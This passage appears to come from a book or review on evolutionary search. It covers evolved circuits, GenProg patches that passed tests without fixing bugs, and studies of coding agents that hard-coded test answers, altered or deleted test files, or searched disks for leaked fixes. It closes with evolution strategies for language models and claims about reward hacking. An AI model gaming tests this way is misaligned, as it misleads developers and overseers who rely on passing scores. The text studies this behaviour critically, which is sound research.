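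The genuine oscillators were puzzling too. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent. Some circuits stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Reloading the circuit made it work again, with the iron on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the same order as before. In earlier experiments, Layzell had evolved circuits that worked only while he was measuring them, because the oscilloscope gave the current a path to ground.

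### Why evolved designs are hard to read

Human designers need to understand a circuit to design it. Thompson says they divide the system into parts, limit how the parts affect one another, and repeat this at each level, which also makes the result easier for other people to read. A fitness function that measures only the output voltage gives no advantage to a circuit with separate parts, and the genome Thompson used did not favour separate parts either. An evolved circuit can therefore use one cell for several purposes, and can make use of leaking charge as well as wires.

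Software can depend on its surroundings in the same way. The parasites in Tierra copied themselves by running a neighbour's code, so their own 45 instructions were not enough to explain how they reproduced.

Evolved programs also tend to accumulate code that does nothing, which researchers in genetic programming call bloat. One explanation is that it protects the useful code from mutation. Suppose a program needs 28 of its instructions, and every copy loses one instruction at random. The loss breaks the program 56 per cent of the time if it has 50 instructions, but only 8 per cent of the time if it has 350. The longer program leaves more working offspring, although the extra code adds nothing to its own score. There is no such protection if every instruction has its own fixed chance of changing, because the 28 necessary ones then change just as often however long the program is.

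Thompson's genome could not grow, but he thinks the same pressure may have reduced the number of cells the circuit needed. If every bit in all hundred cells had been necessary, only about 7 per cent of mutated copies would have escaped damage. With 32 necessary cells, about 42 per cent would have. In both cases, an analyst has to separate a small amount of working material from a large amount that looks much the same.

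### A program that researchers could trace

The digital organisms in Avida that evolved to test whether two numbers match at each bit were easier to analyse. This function, called EQU, gives 1001 for the inputs 1100 and 1010. Avida's only logic instruction is NAND, so an organism must combine at least five NAND operations to perform EQU.

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues took the first organism to perform EQU in each of the 23 populations where that function evolved. They replaced its instructions one at a time with an instruction that did nothing, and checked which functions it could still perform. In the population they studied most closely, this organism had 60 instructions, and replacing any one of 35 of them stopped it from performing EQU. Twenty-two of those 35 were also needed for simpler functions, so this program did not have neatly separate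 parts either.

The researchers could, however, trace its whole lineage. EQU appeared at the 111th step at which an offspring differed from its parent. The mutation just before had disabled a simpler function and reduced fitness by more than half. But when they reversed that mutation in the first organism to perform EQU, the organism could no longer perform it, so the harmful mutation had been a necessary part of the solution.

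The number of necessary instructions ranged from 17 to 43 across the populations, with a median of 28. The lowest count was suspicious because the shortest program the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions. The organism with that count turned out to contain redundant code. If either of two instructions can do a job, removing one at a time does no harm, so the method counts neither as necessary.

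Thompson's procedure avoids this problem because each clamp stays in place. Once the program has clamped one of two interchangeable cells, clamping the other lowers the score. But some cells had effects too small for the noisy measurements to detect, and clamping all of them made the circuit noticeably worse. Thompson had to settle those cases himself by watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time. In Avida, by contrast, a researcher can run the same program on the same inputs and follow every number through the processor.

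### What undecidability does and does not rule out

Another, more general argument is that nobody can predict what an evolved program will do, because program behaviour is undecidable. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to any question about what a program computes, if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. So no automatic checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever produce a forbidden output.

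These proofs concern methods that must work for all programs, including those with unlimited memory, so they do not show that any particular program is impossible to analyse. A deterministic machine with n bits of memory and no new input has only 2ⁿ possible states. Within 2ⁿ steps it must either stop or return to an earlier state, in which case it repeats the same cycle for ever. Running a machine with 10 bits of memory for 1,024 steps is therefore enough to show whether it ever stops. The controllers of the signalling robots were simpler still, requiring only thirty multiplications and some additions per time step. A breeder can also restrict evolution to kinds of program that are easy to check, or stop every program at a time limit.

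The practical difficulty with small controllers is usually the number of cases to check. Gordon and Bentley give the example of a circuit with 80 inputs and no memory. Its behaviour is decidable, but trying each of the 2⁸⁰ input patterns once, at a million per second, would take about 38 billion years. Thompson's circuit had a different problem. Its behaviour could not be predicted from its 1,800 bits alone, because it also depended on the chip.

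### Explaining one run and predicting the next

Even understanding one evolved program completely would be little help in predicting what the next run will produce. Lenski and colleagues found that EQU first appeared after 51 to 721 steps, in genomes of 49 to 356 instructions. The parents of the first organisms to perform EQU could already perform at least four simpler functions, but no single function was common to all the parents.

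Researchers can use repeated runs to predict how often a function will evolve. EQU evolved in 46 per cent of populations when the researchers rewarded all the simpler functions, and in 34 per cent when they stopped rewarding one or two of them. As they had expected, it did not evolve when they rewarded none of them, because selection then no longer preserved the functions from which EQU could develop. An engineer can therefore estimate how likely a behaviour is to evolve under given conditions without knowing what form it will take.

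### Inspection as a form of audit

Inspecting a circuit can answer a specific safety question even when it does not explain the whole design. Thompson's evaluator observed each circuit for only five seconds, and some circuits with feedback loops behave well for a long time and then suddenly change. Later analysis showed that this was unlikely in his circuit, because the input reset the logic to the same state each time it went high, so errors in the logic could not build up from one wave to the next. Short tests could not have shown this. The analysis does not rule out a sudden change, however, because whatever stored the length of the pulse was not part of the logic.

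The inspector has to examine the running system as well as the design. The logic diagrams of Thompson's first frequency-sensitive circuit and its predecessor were identical. But measuring a running system can change it. When Thompson and Layzell connected internal signals to an outside pin, the circuit sometimes stopped working, and Layzell's earlier circuits needed the oscilloscope to work.

### Evolving for more than one chip

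To make the circuit less dependent on one chip, Thompson varied the conditions during evolution. Gordon and Bentley report that he evolved the final population further on five chips, which he kept at the limits of the temperature, supply voltage and other conditions he wanted the circuit to tolerate. Some robustness evolved in four out of five cases.

In a similar experiment under varied conditions, Thompson and Layzell also supplied a 6 MHz clock signal, which circuits could use or ignore. The circuit that evolved used it, and a digital simulation reproduced its behaviour exactly. Because they had changed both the conditions and the available signals, it is unclear which change made the circuit predictable. The simulation also showed many brief signals between the stable states. Thompson took this as a sign that evolution can produce sound digital circuits of a kind that human designers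 would not consider. Such a circuit may be reliable and easy to simulate but still hard to understand.

Varying the test conditions selects only against circuits that depend on the conditions being varied. If Layzell had switched off the laboratory's computers during half of the evaluations, the radio circuits would have scored worse, but he would first have had to suspect that the computers mattered. Variation does not always produce a general solution either. Gordon and Bentley describe an attempt by Julian Miller and a colleague to evolve a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers. Miller and his colleague scored the circuits on a new random selection of the possible multiplications every generation, but no circuit evolved that could do all of them correctly.

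## Evolved program repairs that passed the tests without fixing the bug

Miller scored his evolved multipliers on a sample of the possible inputs. Programmers check software in much the same way, using a test suite that runs the program on chosen inputs and checks something about each result. GenProg, a system that American researchers introduced in 2009, evolves repairs for faulty C programs and uses such a suite as its fitness function.

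### How GenProg searches for a repair

GenProg starts with a faulty program and its tests. At least one test fails because of the bug, and the others pass and represent the behaviour the program should keep. The genome was originally the whole program, but later versions used a list of edits to it. A mutation deletes a statement, swaps two, or copies one from elsewhere in the program, usually near code that the failing test runs. GenProg never writes new statements, because its developers assumed that a program usually already contains the code needed to repair it. Fitness is the number of tests a candidate passes, and the search stops when a candidate passes them all.

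GenProg scores repairs only by the program's tests, so it can delete any behaviour they don't cover without losing fitness. One of its first subjects was a small web server with a security hole in the code for POST requests, which browsers use to send data. None of the server's five tests of ordinary behaviour used POST, and GenProg removed POST altogether. Weimer (2013), one of GenProg's developers, reports in the talk *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* that adding a sixth test was enough to produce a good repair.

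### An empty list, missing files and sleeping programs

MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg's repair returned an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order. The tests also needed to check that the output contained the same numbers as the input. Checking only order and length would allow a program to return the first number over and over.

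In another experiment, the evaluator compared each candidate's output with a text file of correct answers and gave a higher score for a smaller difference. One candidate deleted the answer files when it ran. Lehman and colleagues report that, with the files gone, the evaluator gave that candidate and its peers perfect scores. The researchers saw many perfect scores appear at once, looked at the programs, and found that they were still broken. Because every candidate had the same score, selection could no longer favour any of them.

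Mutation often produces endless loops, so a third project limited how much processor time a candidate could use. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which used almost no processor time and so never reached the limit. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped them.

The empty list passed because of a gap in what the tests checked, which better tests could close. The candidate could delete the answers only because it had permission to change the evaluator's files. Extra tests of the output would not have prevented that, so the files have to be stored where candidates cannot access them.

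Weimer recommends checking every test to see whether an empty program, an endless loop or a program that always crashes could pass it. An empty program would have passed the sorting tests, so a few minutes of checking could have revealed that exploit in advance.

### Fifty-five repairs, re-examined

These stories don't show what share of GenProg's repairs were false. Its published results looked strong. In 2012, *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, by Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, reported that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in open-source programs, at a cost of $8 each. The researchers also published the patches and the code used to test them, so others could check them independently.

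Qi, Long and colleagues at MIT carried out that check in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015). They applied all 414 published patches, ran the patched programs on the test inputs and compared the outputs with the correct ones. Only 110 patches, for 18 of the bugs, gave the right output on every test input, and only 5, for 2 of the bugs, were correct. Of the 110 that passed, 104 were equivalent to deleting one piece of code or making a function or program stop early.

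The other 304 patches had counted as repairs because of faults in the evaluator. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program had exited without reporting an error, whatever image it produced. For PHP, a programming language, the evaluator read only part of the exit code, the number a program returns when it ends, and a crash left that part at zero, which meant success. PHP's test script was also written in PHP and ran on the patched version, so a bad patch could affect the script testing it. Weimer had described the crash exploit in his 2013 talk.

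Some of the deletions were dangerous. One libtiff bug was a faulty check for numbers too large to store. A test made the check fail when it shouldn't have, but no test required the check to work, so GenProg deleted it. This reopened a security hole that could let a remote attacker run their own code.

Qi and colleagues examined two similar systems and then built a fourth, Kali, which can only remove functionality.

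| System | How it searches | Bugs it reportedly fixed | Bugs with a patch that passed | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | Evolution | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | Random search | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | Search that skips equivalent patches | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | Deletions only | – | 27 | 3 |

Evolution gave GenProg no visible advantage here. For most of these bugs, the faulty program failed only one test, so a partial repair scored no better than the original program and selection could not favour it.

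All four systems worked on bugs from one benchmark, which GenProg's developers had assembled. Qi and colleagues accept that patches that delete code should pass less often where tests cover the faulty code better. They also cite a study of 224 bugs in Java programs, in which researchers manually checked 42 passing patches from GenProg and two other systems and found 8 that were undoubtedly correct, a better rate but still a minority.

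### How GenProg's developers answered

GenProg's developers had acknowledged the weakness of tests before the re-examination. In a 2013 formula, Weimer defined the quality of a repair as the lower of the technique's quality and the test suite's quality. The developers' later retrospective, *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), does not dispute the MIT counts. It presents GenProg mainly as proof that a program can generate useful patches for real software at all, and it agrees that tests are always partial. A patch that satisfies the tests but not the full requirements is said to overfit, by analogy with a statistical model that fits its data too closely. Researchers now look for overfitting with hidden tests, random inputs and comparison with a human developer's patch.

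They argue that this last comparison is too strict. One GenProg patch for a directory server removed a faulty loop, and doing so limited the server to request tags up to 127. The official repair has no such limit, but the server defines only 30 tags, so the two repairs behave identically in practice. The objection is weaker against the MIT study, because for each incorrect patch, Qi and colleagues produced a test case that it failed.

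They also argue that deletion is sometimes acceptable. In a trial on recorded web traffic, a GenProg patch closed a security hole in PHP but disabled one kind of text replacement, and the share of responses that changed was not statistically different from zero. An operator under attack at night might well want such a patch. But GenProg cannot distinguish this deletion from the one that reopened the hole in libtiff, since both pass the tests.

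### Why passing is weak evidence after a search

Suppose that a correct candidate always passes the tests. Let p be the probability that a candidate is correct, and q the probability that it is wrong but passes anyway. The share of passing candidates that are correct is then

p / (p + q)

If p is 0.00001 and q is 0.0001, ten million candidates include about 100 correct ones and 1,000 wrong ones that pass the tests. About 100 of the 1,100 that pass, or 9 per cent, are correct.

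The tests in this example reject 9,999 of every 10,000 wrong candidates, so they are not lax. The share of passing candidates that are correct is low because correct candidates are even rarer than the wrong ones that pass. A longer search doesn't raise this share, because it finds more of both in the same proportion.

Now suppose that a programmer's fixes are right half the time, and that the tests miss one in ten of her wrong ones. Then p is 0.5, q is 0.05, and 91 per cent of her passing fixes are correct, although these tests miss a far larger share of wrong fixes. A test suite can therefore work well for a team of programmers for years and still be a poor fitness function.

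The formula treats candidates as independent draws, but an evolutionary search makes new candidates from earlier high scorers, so p and q change as the search goes on. Selection still depends only on the score, so it cannot favour a correct candidate over a wrong one that also passes.

The values of p and q above are invented, and real ones can be worse. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, studied the patches that two later repair systems, SPR and Prophet, could produce. For each bug, these typically included at most one correct patch and orders of magnitude more wrong patches that passed the tests. If q is a hundred times p, the correct share of passing patches falls to about 1 per cent.

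### What better tests change

Extra tests reduce q without changing p. If they reject 99 per cent of the wrong candidates that used to pass, q in the first example falls to 0.000001 and the share of passing candidates that are correct rises from 9 to 91 per cent. The search takes longer, because passing candidates are ten times rarer.

Better tests can't lead to a correct patch if the search has none to find. Qi and colleagues fixed GenProg's evaluator, added a test to expose each wrong patch, and ran the searches again. GenProg produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. When the researchers added tests against those, it produced no patches. One likely reason is that GenProg can only rearrange existing statements. SPR can make a wider range of changes, and its possible patches include correct ones for 20 of the 105 bugs, but only 3 of those were within GenProg's reach.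 The added tests were still useful because they ruled out wrong patches, which are worse for a developer than no patch.

The other way to improve the share is to raise p. Prophet learns from patches people wrote and tries similar ones first. It found correct patches for 14 of the 105 bugs. Large language models take this approach much further, having learned from far more code.

### Coding agents and their tests

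A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files and run commands, usually in a loop of writing code and testing it. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) measured how often such agents exploit their tests. They gave each agent 154 hard programming problems. For each problem, the agent worked in a folder containing the test script and most of the test cases, and could read or change both. The researchers held back 30 per cent of the test cases, up to ten per problem, without telling the agents.

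On the 145 problems with sound tests, clear exploits were rare. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, wrote test answers into its program once, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, did so three times. Google's Gemini CLI altered the test files once. Claude Code also submitted shortcuts in 21 per cent of cases, such as solving small inputs properly and returning a fixed guess for large ones. Gabor and colleagues consider these shortcuts undesirable but don't count them as reward hacking.

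The remaining nine problems had faulty tests, most of which rejected valid answers. Codex hard-coded answers on four of them, Claude Code on three and Gemini on two. The formula predicts this, because when a correct program cannot pass, any program that passes must be incorrect.

With sound tests, Claude Code passed all the visible cases on 70 problems, and 61 of those 70 solutions were legitimate and also passed the hidden cases. For Codex, it was 112 of 114 solutions. The tasks are too different for a close comparison with GenProg's 5 correct patches out of 110, but a much larger p would produce this kind of difference.

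Gemini also sometimes deleted the test script, after solving the problem correctly. Gabor and colleagues think it had learned in training to clean up test files. Gemini gained nothing from the deletion, whereas a GenProg candidate got a perfect score by deleting its evaluator's files. A program that deletes test files is therefore not necessarily exploiting the tests.

### Hidden tests and model judges

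The EvilGenie team compared the hidden cases with a second method, in which another language model reads the solution and judges whether it is legitimate. No hard-coded solution to a sound problem passed the hidden cases, but three of Claude Code's shortcuts did, and four legitimate solutions looked suspicious because each failed one hidden case. The judges did better. On sound problems, two of the seven models tested as judges made no mistakes, and GPT-5 wrongly flagged one solution. The 12 true cases were too few to rank the best judges. People also checked only a sample of the solutions that no method had flagged, so some exploits may have gone undetected.

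The hidden cases were a random part of the original test suite, so they had the same gaps as the visible ones. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), agents worked from written specifications to build 30 systems, ranging from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. Its visible tests checked features one at a time, while its hidden tests combined them. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables or group rows, and a hidden test would do both in one query. The measure is the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

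Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code's pass rate was on average 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. This gap grew with the size of the system, though size explains only about a fifth of the variation. The largest gap was 21 points for systems that take under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points for those over 25,000, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. One agent's "compiler" was 2,900 lines of stored answers to the test inputs.

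Zhao and colleagues call any positive gap reward hacking. That definition is too broad, because a program whose features work separately but fail together may just be badly engineered. Gabor and colleagues would class an honest failure of that kind as legitimate but incorrect. Hidden tests measure how far a passing score overstates a program's quality, but a person or model has to read the code to find out why.

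### Searching for the answer

Many coding tasks for training and testing come from the history of real projects. The agent gets the code as it was before a bug was fixed, and if the task's builders were careless, the stored history still contains the fix. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, removed all such traces, cut off the network, and gave nine models 20 tasks from three large projects, three times each. Any attempt to look up the fix would fail but would still appear in the record of the agent's commands.

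Nearly every model tried to find the existing fix. Some looked for later versions of the code, then for deleted records in the project's storage, and then searched the whole disk. One DeepSeek model wrote in its reasoning that benchmark builders often copy a project at an earlier point, so the fix might still be there. Attempts were most common on the harder tasks, and there were none on two easy ones, one of which was correcting an email address. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, whose only recorded match was a look at installed packages during a task about a build failure, which Gui accepts as normal work.

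Some of the behaviour that Gui counts against the models may be innocent. An engineer asked to fix a bug in Linux might well check whether somebody had already fixed it. The study shows that these models look for existing answers when a task is hard, but it gives no rate of successful cheating, because there were no existing answers to find. It also did not include OpenAI's models.

### How much of this is due to evolution

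Gradient training produced all of these models, and they still hard-coded answers and altered tests. RSRepair, which uses random search, produced the same false repairs as GenProg, and 37 of its 44 passing patches amounted to deletions. This kind of failure therefore doesn't require evolution. It can arise whenever an optimiser is scored on tests that a wrong program can pass, including when a language model writes the mutations for an evolutionary search.

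The method affects what the exploits look like. GenProg can only delete and rearrange statements, so it would practically never assemble 2,900 lines of stored answers. Deletion is the easiest way for it to make a failing test pass. GenProg also starts afresh with each bug, so an exploit stays in one patch, whereas a behaviour that a model learns in training can recur in every later task. Gui believes that the models learned to look for answers in training environments that leaked them. That is plausible, but he did not compare models trained with and without such leaks.

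Zhao and colleagues ran the SpecBench agents under three search strategies, which allows a rough check on the effect of selection. One strategy repeatedly picked the highest-scoring version of the program for the agent to modify, and another continued from the latest version. Claude Code's gap was about the same under all three. Picking the highest-scoring version gave Codex its best results on the hidden tests, but it gave OpenCode, another agent, its largest gap.

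## Evolution and gradient training applied to the same networks

GenProg and the coding agents differ in so many ways that comparing their exploits can't isolate the effect of evolution. A better test is to train the same kind of network on the same task, once by evolution and once by gradient training. Researchers have done this on a large scale since 2017, first with game players and simulated robots and then with language models.

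### Games and simulated robots

At OpenAI, Salimans and colleagues compared evolution strategies with TRPO, a policy-gradient method, on six simulated control tasks, using networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. Evolution strategies matched TRPO's final performance on all six. They needed 0.3 times as much simulated experience as TRPO for swimming, but 6.9 times as much for hopping and 7.9 times as much for two-legged walking.

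The same team also trained networks on 51 Atari games and compared the scores with published results for A3C, another policy-gradient method. Evolution strategies did better on 23 games and worse on 28. They used about three times as many game frames but roughly the same computation, because they skip backpropagation. Scores on individual games often differed greatly. Evolution strategies scored 11,200 on Kangaroo, where A3C scored 106, but only 9.5 on Breakout, where A3C scored 552. On Q*bert, where a later evolution strategy found a bug worth nearly a million points, this one scored 147.5 and A3C scored 13,752.

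The main advantage of evolution was speed. Teaching a simulated humanoid to walk took 11 hours on one 18-core machine, about as long as reinforcement learning, but only 10 minutes on 1,440 cores. Some of the humanoids walked sideways or backwards, which the researchers never saw with TRPO, a gradient-based reinforcement learning method.

Evolution strategies estimate a gradient from scores. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues at Uber AI Labs, 2017) instead tested plain mutation and selection. Its genetic algorithm kept the best of about a thousand networks in each generation and copied them with random changes to all the weights, without crossover. Each network had over four million weights, and many researchers had assumed that such a simple method would fail on networks that large.

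They tried 13 Atari games and compared the scores with published ones for A3C, evolution strategies and DQN, which learns to predict the future reward of each action. They also tested random search, which generates networks at random and keeps the best. These are four of the games:

| Game | DQN | A3C | Evolution strategies | Random search | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 4,359 | 22,140 | 1,440 | 1,197 | 1,850 |
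| Atlantis | 279,987 | 911,091 | 1,267,410 | 26,371 | 76,273 |
| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 370 | 1,164 | 4,536 |
| Kangaroo | 7,259 | 94 | 11,200 | 1,099 | 3,790 |

A3C had the best score on four of the 13 games, and each of the other three trained methods had the best score on three. The genetic algorithm took about four hours on one powerful desktop computer, compared with seven to ten days for DQN, although DQN saw only a fifth as many frames. The genetic algorithm did badly on the walking humanoid, taking about 15 times as long as evolution strategies to reach a slightly worse result.

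Random search beat DQN on three of the 13 games, beat evolution strategies on three, and beat A3C on six. A high score on those games is therefore weak evidence that a training method works well. The genetic algorithm still beat random search on all 13, and the difference was statistically significant on nine, so selection improved the scores.

### Why averaging favours tolerant weights

Evolution strategies maximise the average score of many perturbed copies of a parent network. In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) argue that evolution strategies therefore find different solutions from methods that maximise the score of a single network.

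Suppose that a network with one weight has two good settings. The first scores 10, but the score drops by 1,000 times the square of any error in the weight. The second scores only 8 and drops by 10 times the square. If the perturbations have standard deviation σ, the average squared error is σ², so the copies around the two settings score on average

10 − 1,000σ² and 8 − 10σ²

With σ = 0.1, these averages are 0 and 7.9, and the second setting wins easily. With σ = 0.01, they are 9.9 and just under 8, and the first wins. For smooth functions in general, the average is approximately

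F(θ) + (σ²/2) · Σ ∂²F/∂θᵢ²

The sum runs over all the weights. At a peak its terms are negative, and they are larger in magnitude when the peak is sharper. The sum has many terms in a large network, so even small perturbations can rule out a sharp peak.

This objective does not include the parent's own score. In one of Lehman and colleagues' two-dimensional test problems, the score rose towards a central point but dropped to zero in a small hole around it. With large perturbations, the search settled in the middle of the hole, where the parent scored zero but most of its copies landed in the high-scoring area outside. In another problem, the score rose along a path that steadily narrowed. A search with large perturbations stopped partway because too many copies landed outside the path.

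The researchers then tested the walking humanoid, using ten networks trained by evolution strategies, ten by TRPO and ten by a genetic algorithm. All the networks scored about 6,000 and had about 167,000 weights. When random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 was added to the weights, the networks from evolution strategies kept significantly more of their performance than the others. Evolution strategies had used the same amount of noise in training, so the test suited those networks. The genetic algorithm had used noise about nine times smaller, because larger mutations destroyed too many good networks.

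TRPO's networks also tolerated changes to their weights significantly better than the genetic algorithm's, although TRPO never perturbs weights. Tolerance comes from scoring a whole group of altered copies together instead of selecting the best individuals, so it is not a general trait of evolved networks. Lehman and colleagues leave open whether networks that tolerate changed weights also cope better with changed surroundings.

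A later note, *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020), argues that the two estimates become the same as the number of copies grows. This is compatible with what Lehman and colleagues found, because the note's proof uses finite differences with perturbations the same size as the evolution strategy's, whereas they compared the strategy with finite differences that use very small perturbations. They agree that the contrast disappears as σ shrinks.

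### Language models and a population of thirty

Until recently, researchers had used evolution strategies only on networks with up to a few million weights. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used them to fine-tune language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, adjusting every weight to suit a particular task. The models had already learned from text by gradient training.

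The task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The researchers trained on 200 problems and tested on 2,000 others. Each update used only 30 perturbed copies, whereas earlier work with far smaller networks had used 10,000 or more. They compared the results with two reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

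In the original experiments, evolution strategies beat both methods on all seven models. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues then repeated the comparison at Berkeley on two of those models, using Qiu's evolution code and a different implementation of GRPO (*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, 2026). The table shows the percentage of Countdown problems solved. Qiu's GRPO runs used groups of 30.

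| Model | Before fine-tuning | GRPO (Qiu) | Evolution strategies (Qiu) | GRPO (Abdi) | Evolution strategies (Abdi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 | – | – |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.8 | 37.3 | 56.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 3B | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 | – | – |
| Qwen 7B | 31.2 | 52.8 | 66.8 | – | – |
| Llama 1B | 0.4 | 13.0 | 16.8 | 37.6 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3B | 3.2 | 38.8 | 51.6 | – | – |
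| Llama 8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 | – | – |

The two teams' evolution results for Llama 1B nearly agree, but GRPO did almost three times as well in Abdi's runs as in Qiu's. For Qwen 1.5B, both methods did better in Abdi's runs, GRPO by much more. This suggests that much of the advantage Qiu and colleagues reported for evolution came from a weak GRPO baseline, although they tried four settings per model. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Abdi and colleagues report the best accuracy reached during training, while Qiu and colleagues report the accuracy after a fixed amount of training.

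Abdi and colleagues also trained both models on three sets of mathematics problems. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by no more than about four percentage points. Abdi and colleagues say evolution strategies came within three to four points of GRPO for both models, but this overlooks the 22-point gap for Llama on Countdown. Even so, it is surprising that 30 random directions are enough to train a model with over a billion weights at all.

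### Drift and forgetting

An update built from so few directions consists mostly of changes that have nothing to do with the task. Suppose that the score rises steadily in one direction and does not depend on the others. With n copies and d weights, the useful part of the update is only about

√(n/d)

times as long as the whole. For 30 copies and 1.5 billion weights, that is about one part in 7,000. The useful parts add up from one update to the next, while the rest partly cancel out. But after 500 updates, the total change is still about 300 times as long as its useful part.

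This is a simplified model, but the measurements fit it quite well. Qiu and colleagues found that on Countdown, the size of the weight changes in most models was hardly distinguishable from that of a random walk. Abdi and colleagues found that after 500 updates, the change in Qwen 1.5B was about a thousand times larger under evolution strategies than under GRPO. GRPO left about 95 per cent of the weights practically unchanged, while evolution strategies changed most of them.

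Many of these changes do not reduce accuracy on Countdown, but they can reduce it on other tasks. Abdi and colleagues repeatedly tested the same model on HellaSwag, a set of questions about which ending best continues a short description. Under evolution strategies, Countdown accuracy stopped improving after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10 per cent below its best level. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed steady.

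Selection cannot prevent this loss, because the Countdown score doesn't measure any other ability. Testing perturbed copies doesn't prevent it either, because the copies only have to solve Countdown. With Qiu's settings, the random part of 500 updates also moves a typical weight by about 0.002, twice the standard deviation of the perturbations.

The evidence for forgetting comes from one model and one older ability, so the extent of forgetting in other models and abilities is uncertain. Abdi and colleagues also mention that GRPO's objective can include a penalty for moving away from the original model. To the extent that this penalty protects older abilities, the difference in forgetting comes from the objective rather than from evolution. A researcher could add a similar penalty to an evolutionary score.

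### Making larger populations affordable

A larger population reduces the drift, since quadrupling the number of copies halves the irrelevant part of the update relative to the useful part. But each copy needs its own perturbation of every weight. EGGROLL, a method that Sarkar and colleagues introduced in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), reduces the computation these perturbations require.

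A layer of a language model multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Instead of drawing a random number for every entry, EGGROLL builds the perturbation from two thin matrices:

E = ABᵀ / √r

For a weight matrix with m rows and n columns, A has m rows, B has n rows, and both have r columns. If r is 1 and the weight matrix is 4,096 by 4,096, A and B together take 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. The copies can share the multiplication by the original weights, and each then adds its own small correction. *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (2026), which uses the method on a different kind of network, states that EGGROLL regenerates the random numbers when needed instead of storing them.

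Each perturbation can change the matrix only in a very restricted way, but the sum of many is much less restricted. Sarkar's experiments always used enough copies for the combined update to have full rank. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that the restriction adds very little noise to the estimate. For a score that is nearly linear around the parent, it increases the variance by 0.098 per cent at a width of 4,096.

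The paper also proposes a variant that runs one copy for each random direction instead of a mirrored pair. Given the same running time, this variant did better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 fine-tuning tests on models with up to 14 billion weights, and was never significantly worse. These tests compare one evolution strategy with another, so they do not show whether either forgets less than GRPO.

### Whether evolution strategies exploit rewards less

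Qiu and colleagues also claim that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking, based on an experiment in teaching Qwen 7B to give short answers. If this held in general, it would matter a great deal for the choice of training method.

The reward compared the length of the model's answer y with the length of a stored correct answer s, in characters:

R = −|len(y) − len(s)|

The published scores are positive, with a peak near 1, so the researchers must have rescaled them. The training set had two questions. One was "Solve: 3 + 5 =", with the stored answer "8", and the other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can, with the answer "No". The test set had eight similar questions, such as one asking for the capital of France.

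Evolution strategies were compared only with GRPO. When GRPO had no penalty for moving away from the original model, or a very weak one, it sometimes exploited the reward by producing short strings of meaningless symbols. Evolution strategies had no such penalty and never did this, while getting about the same reward or slightly more. A somewhat stronger penalty stopped the exploit in GRPO, and one such setting reached a reward of 0.911, close to the 0.919 of the best evolution setting.

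However, GRPO's answers had moved further from the original model's. KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to the same text, averaged 1.59 for that GRPO setting and 0.81 for the best evolution setting. This is consistent with the finding about forgetting, because Qiu and colleagues measured divergence only on the eight short questions. A model can answer those much as before and still lose an ability that they don't test.

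This reward ignores whether an answer is correct. For 3 + 5, "8", "9" and "#" all earn full marks. The exploit therefore scores the same as a correct short answer, and a model that can already answer "8" gains nothing from it. In most of the earlier cases, from the falling towers to Q*bert, the exploit scored more than the behaviour the designer wanted. The experiment doesn't show what evolution strategies would do when an exploit scores higher.

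Qiu and colleagues also ran evolution strategies only twelve times, four at each of three perturbation sizes. If the method exploited the reward in one run out of five on average, there would still be about a 7 per cent chance of seeing no exploits in twelve runs. Qiu and colleagues do not report how many GRPO runs exploited the reward, and they leave those runs out of their averages.

Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. GRPO draws each word or symbol at random, so it may produce a meaningless symbol by chance, receive a reward for it and make it more probable. In their evolution runs, each copy always chose its most probable next symbol, so the only randomness came from the weights. This is a plausible explanation of how a method finds an exploit.

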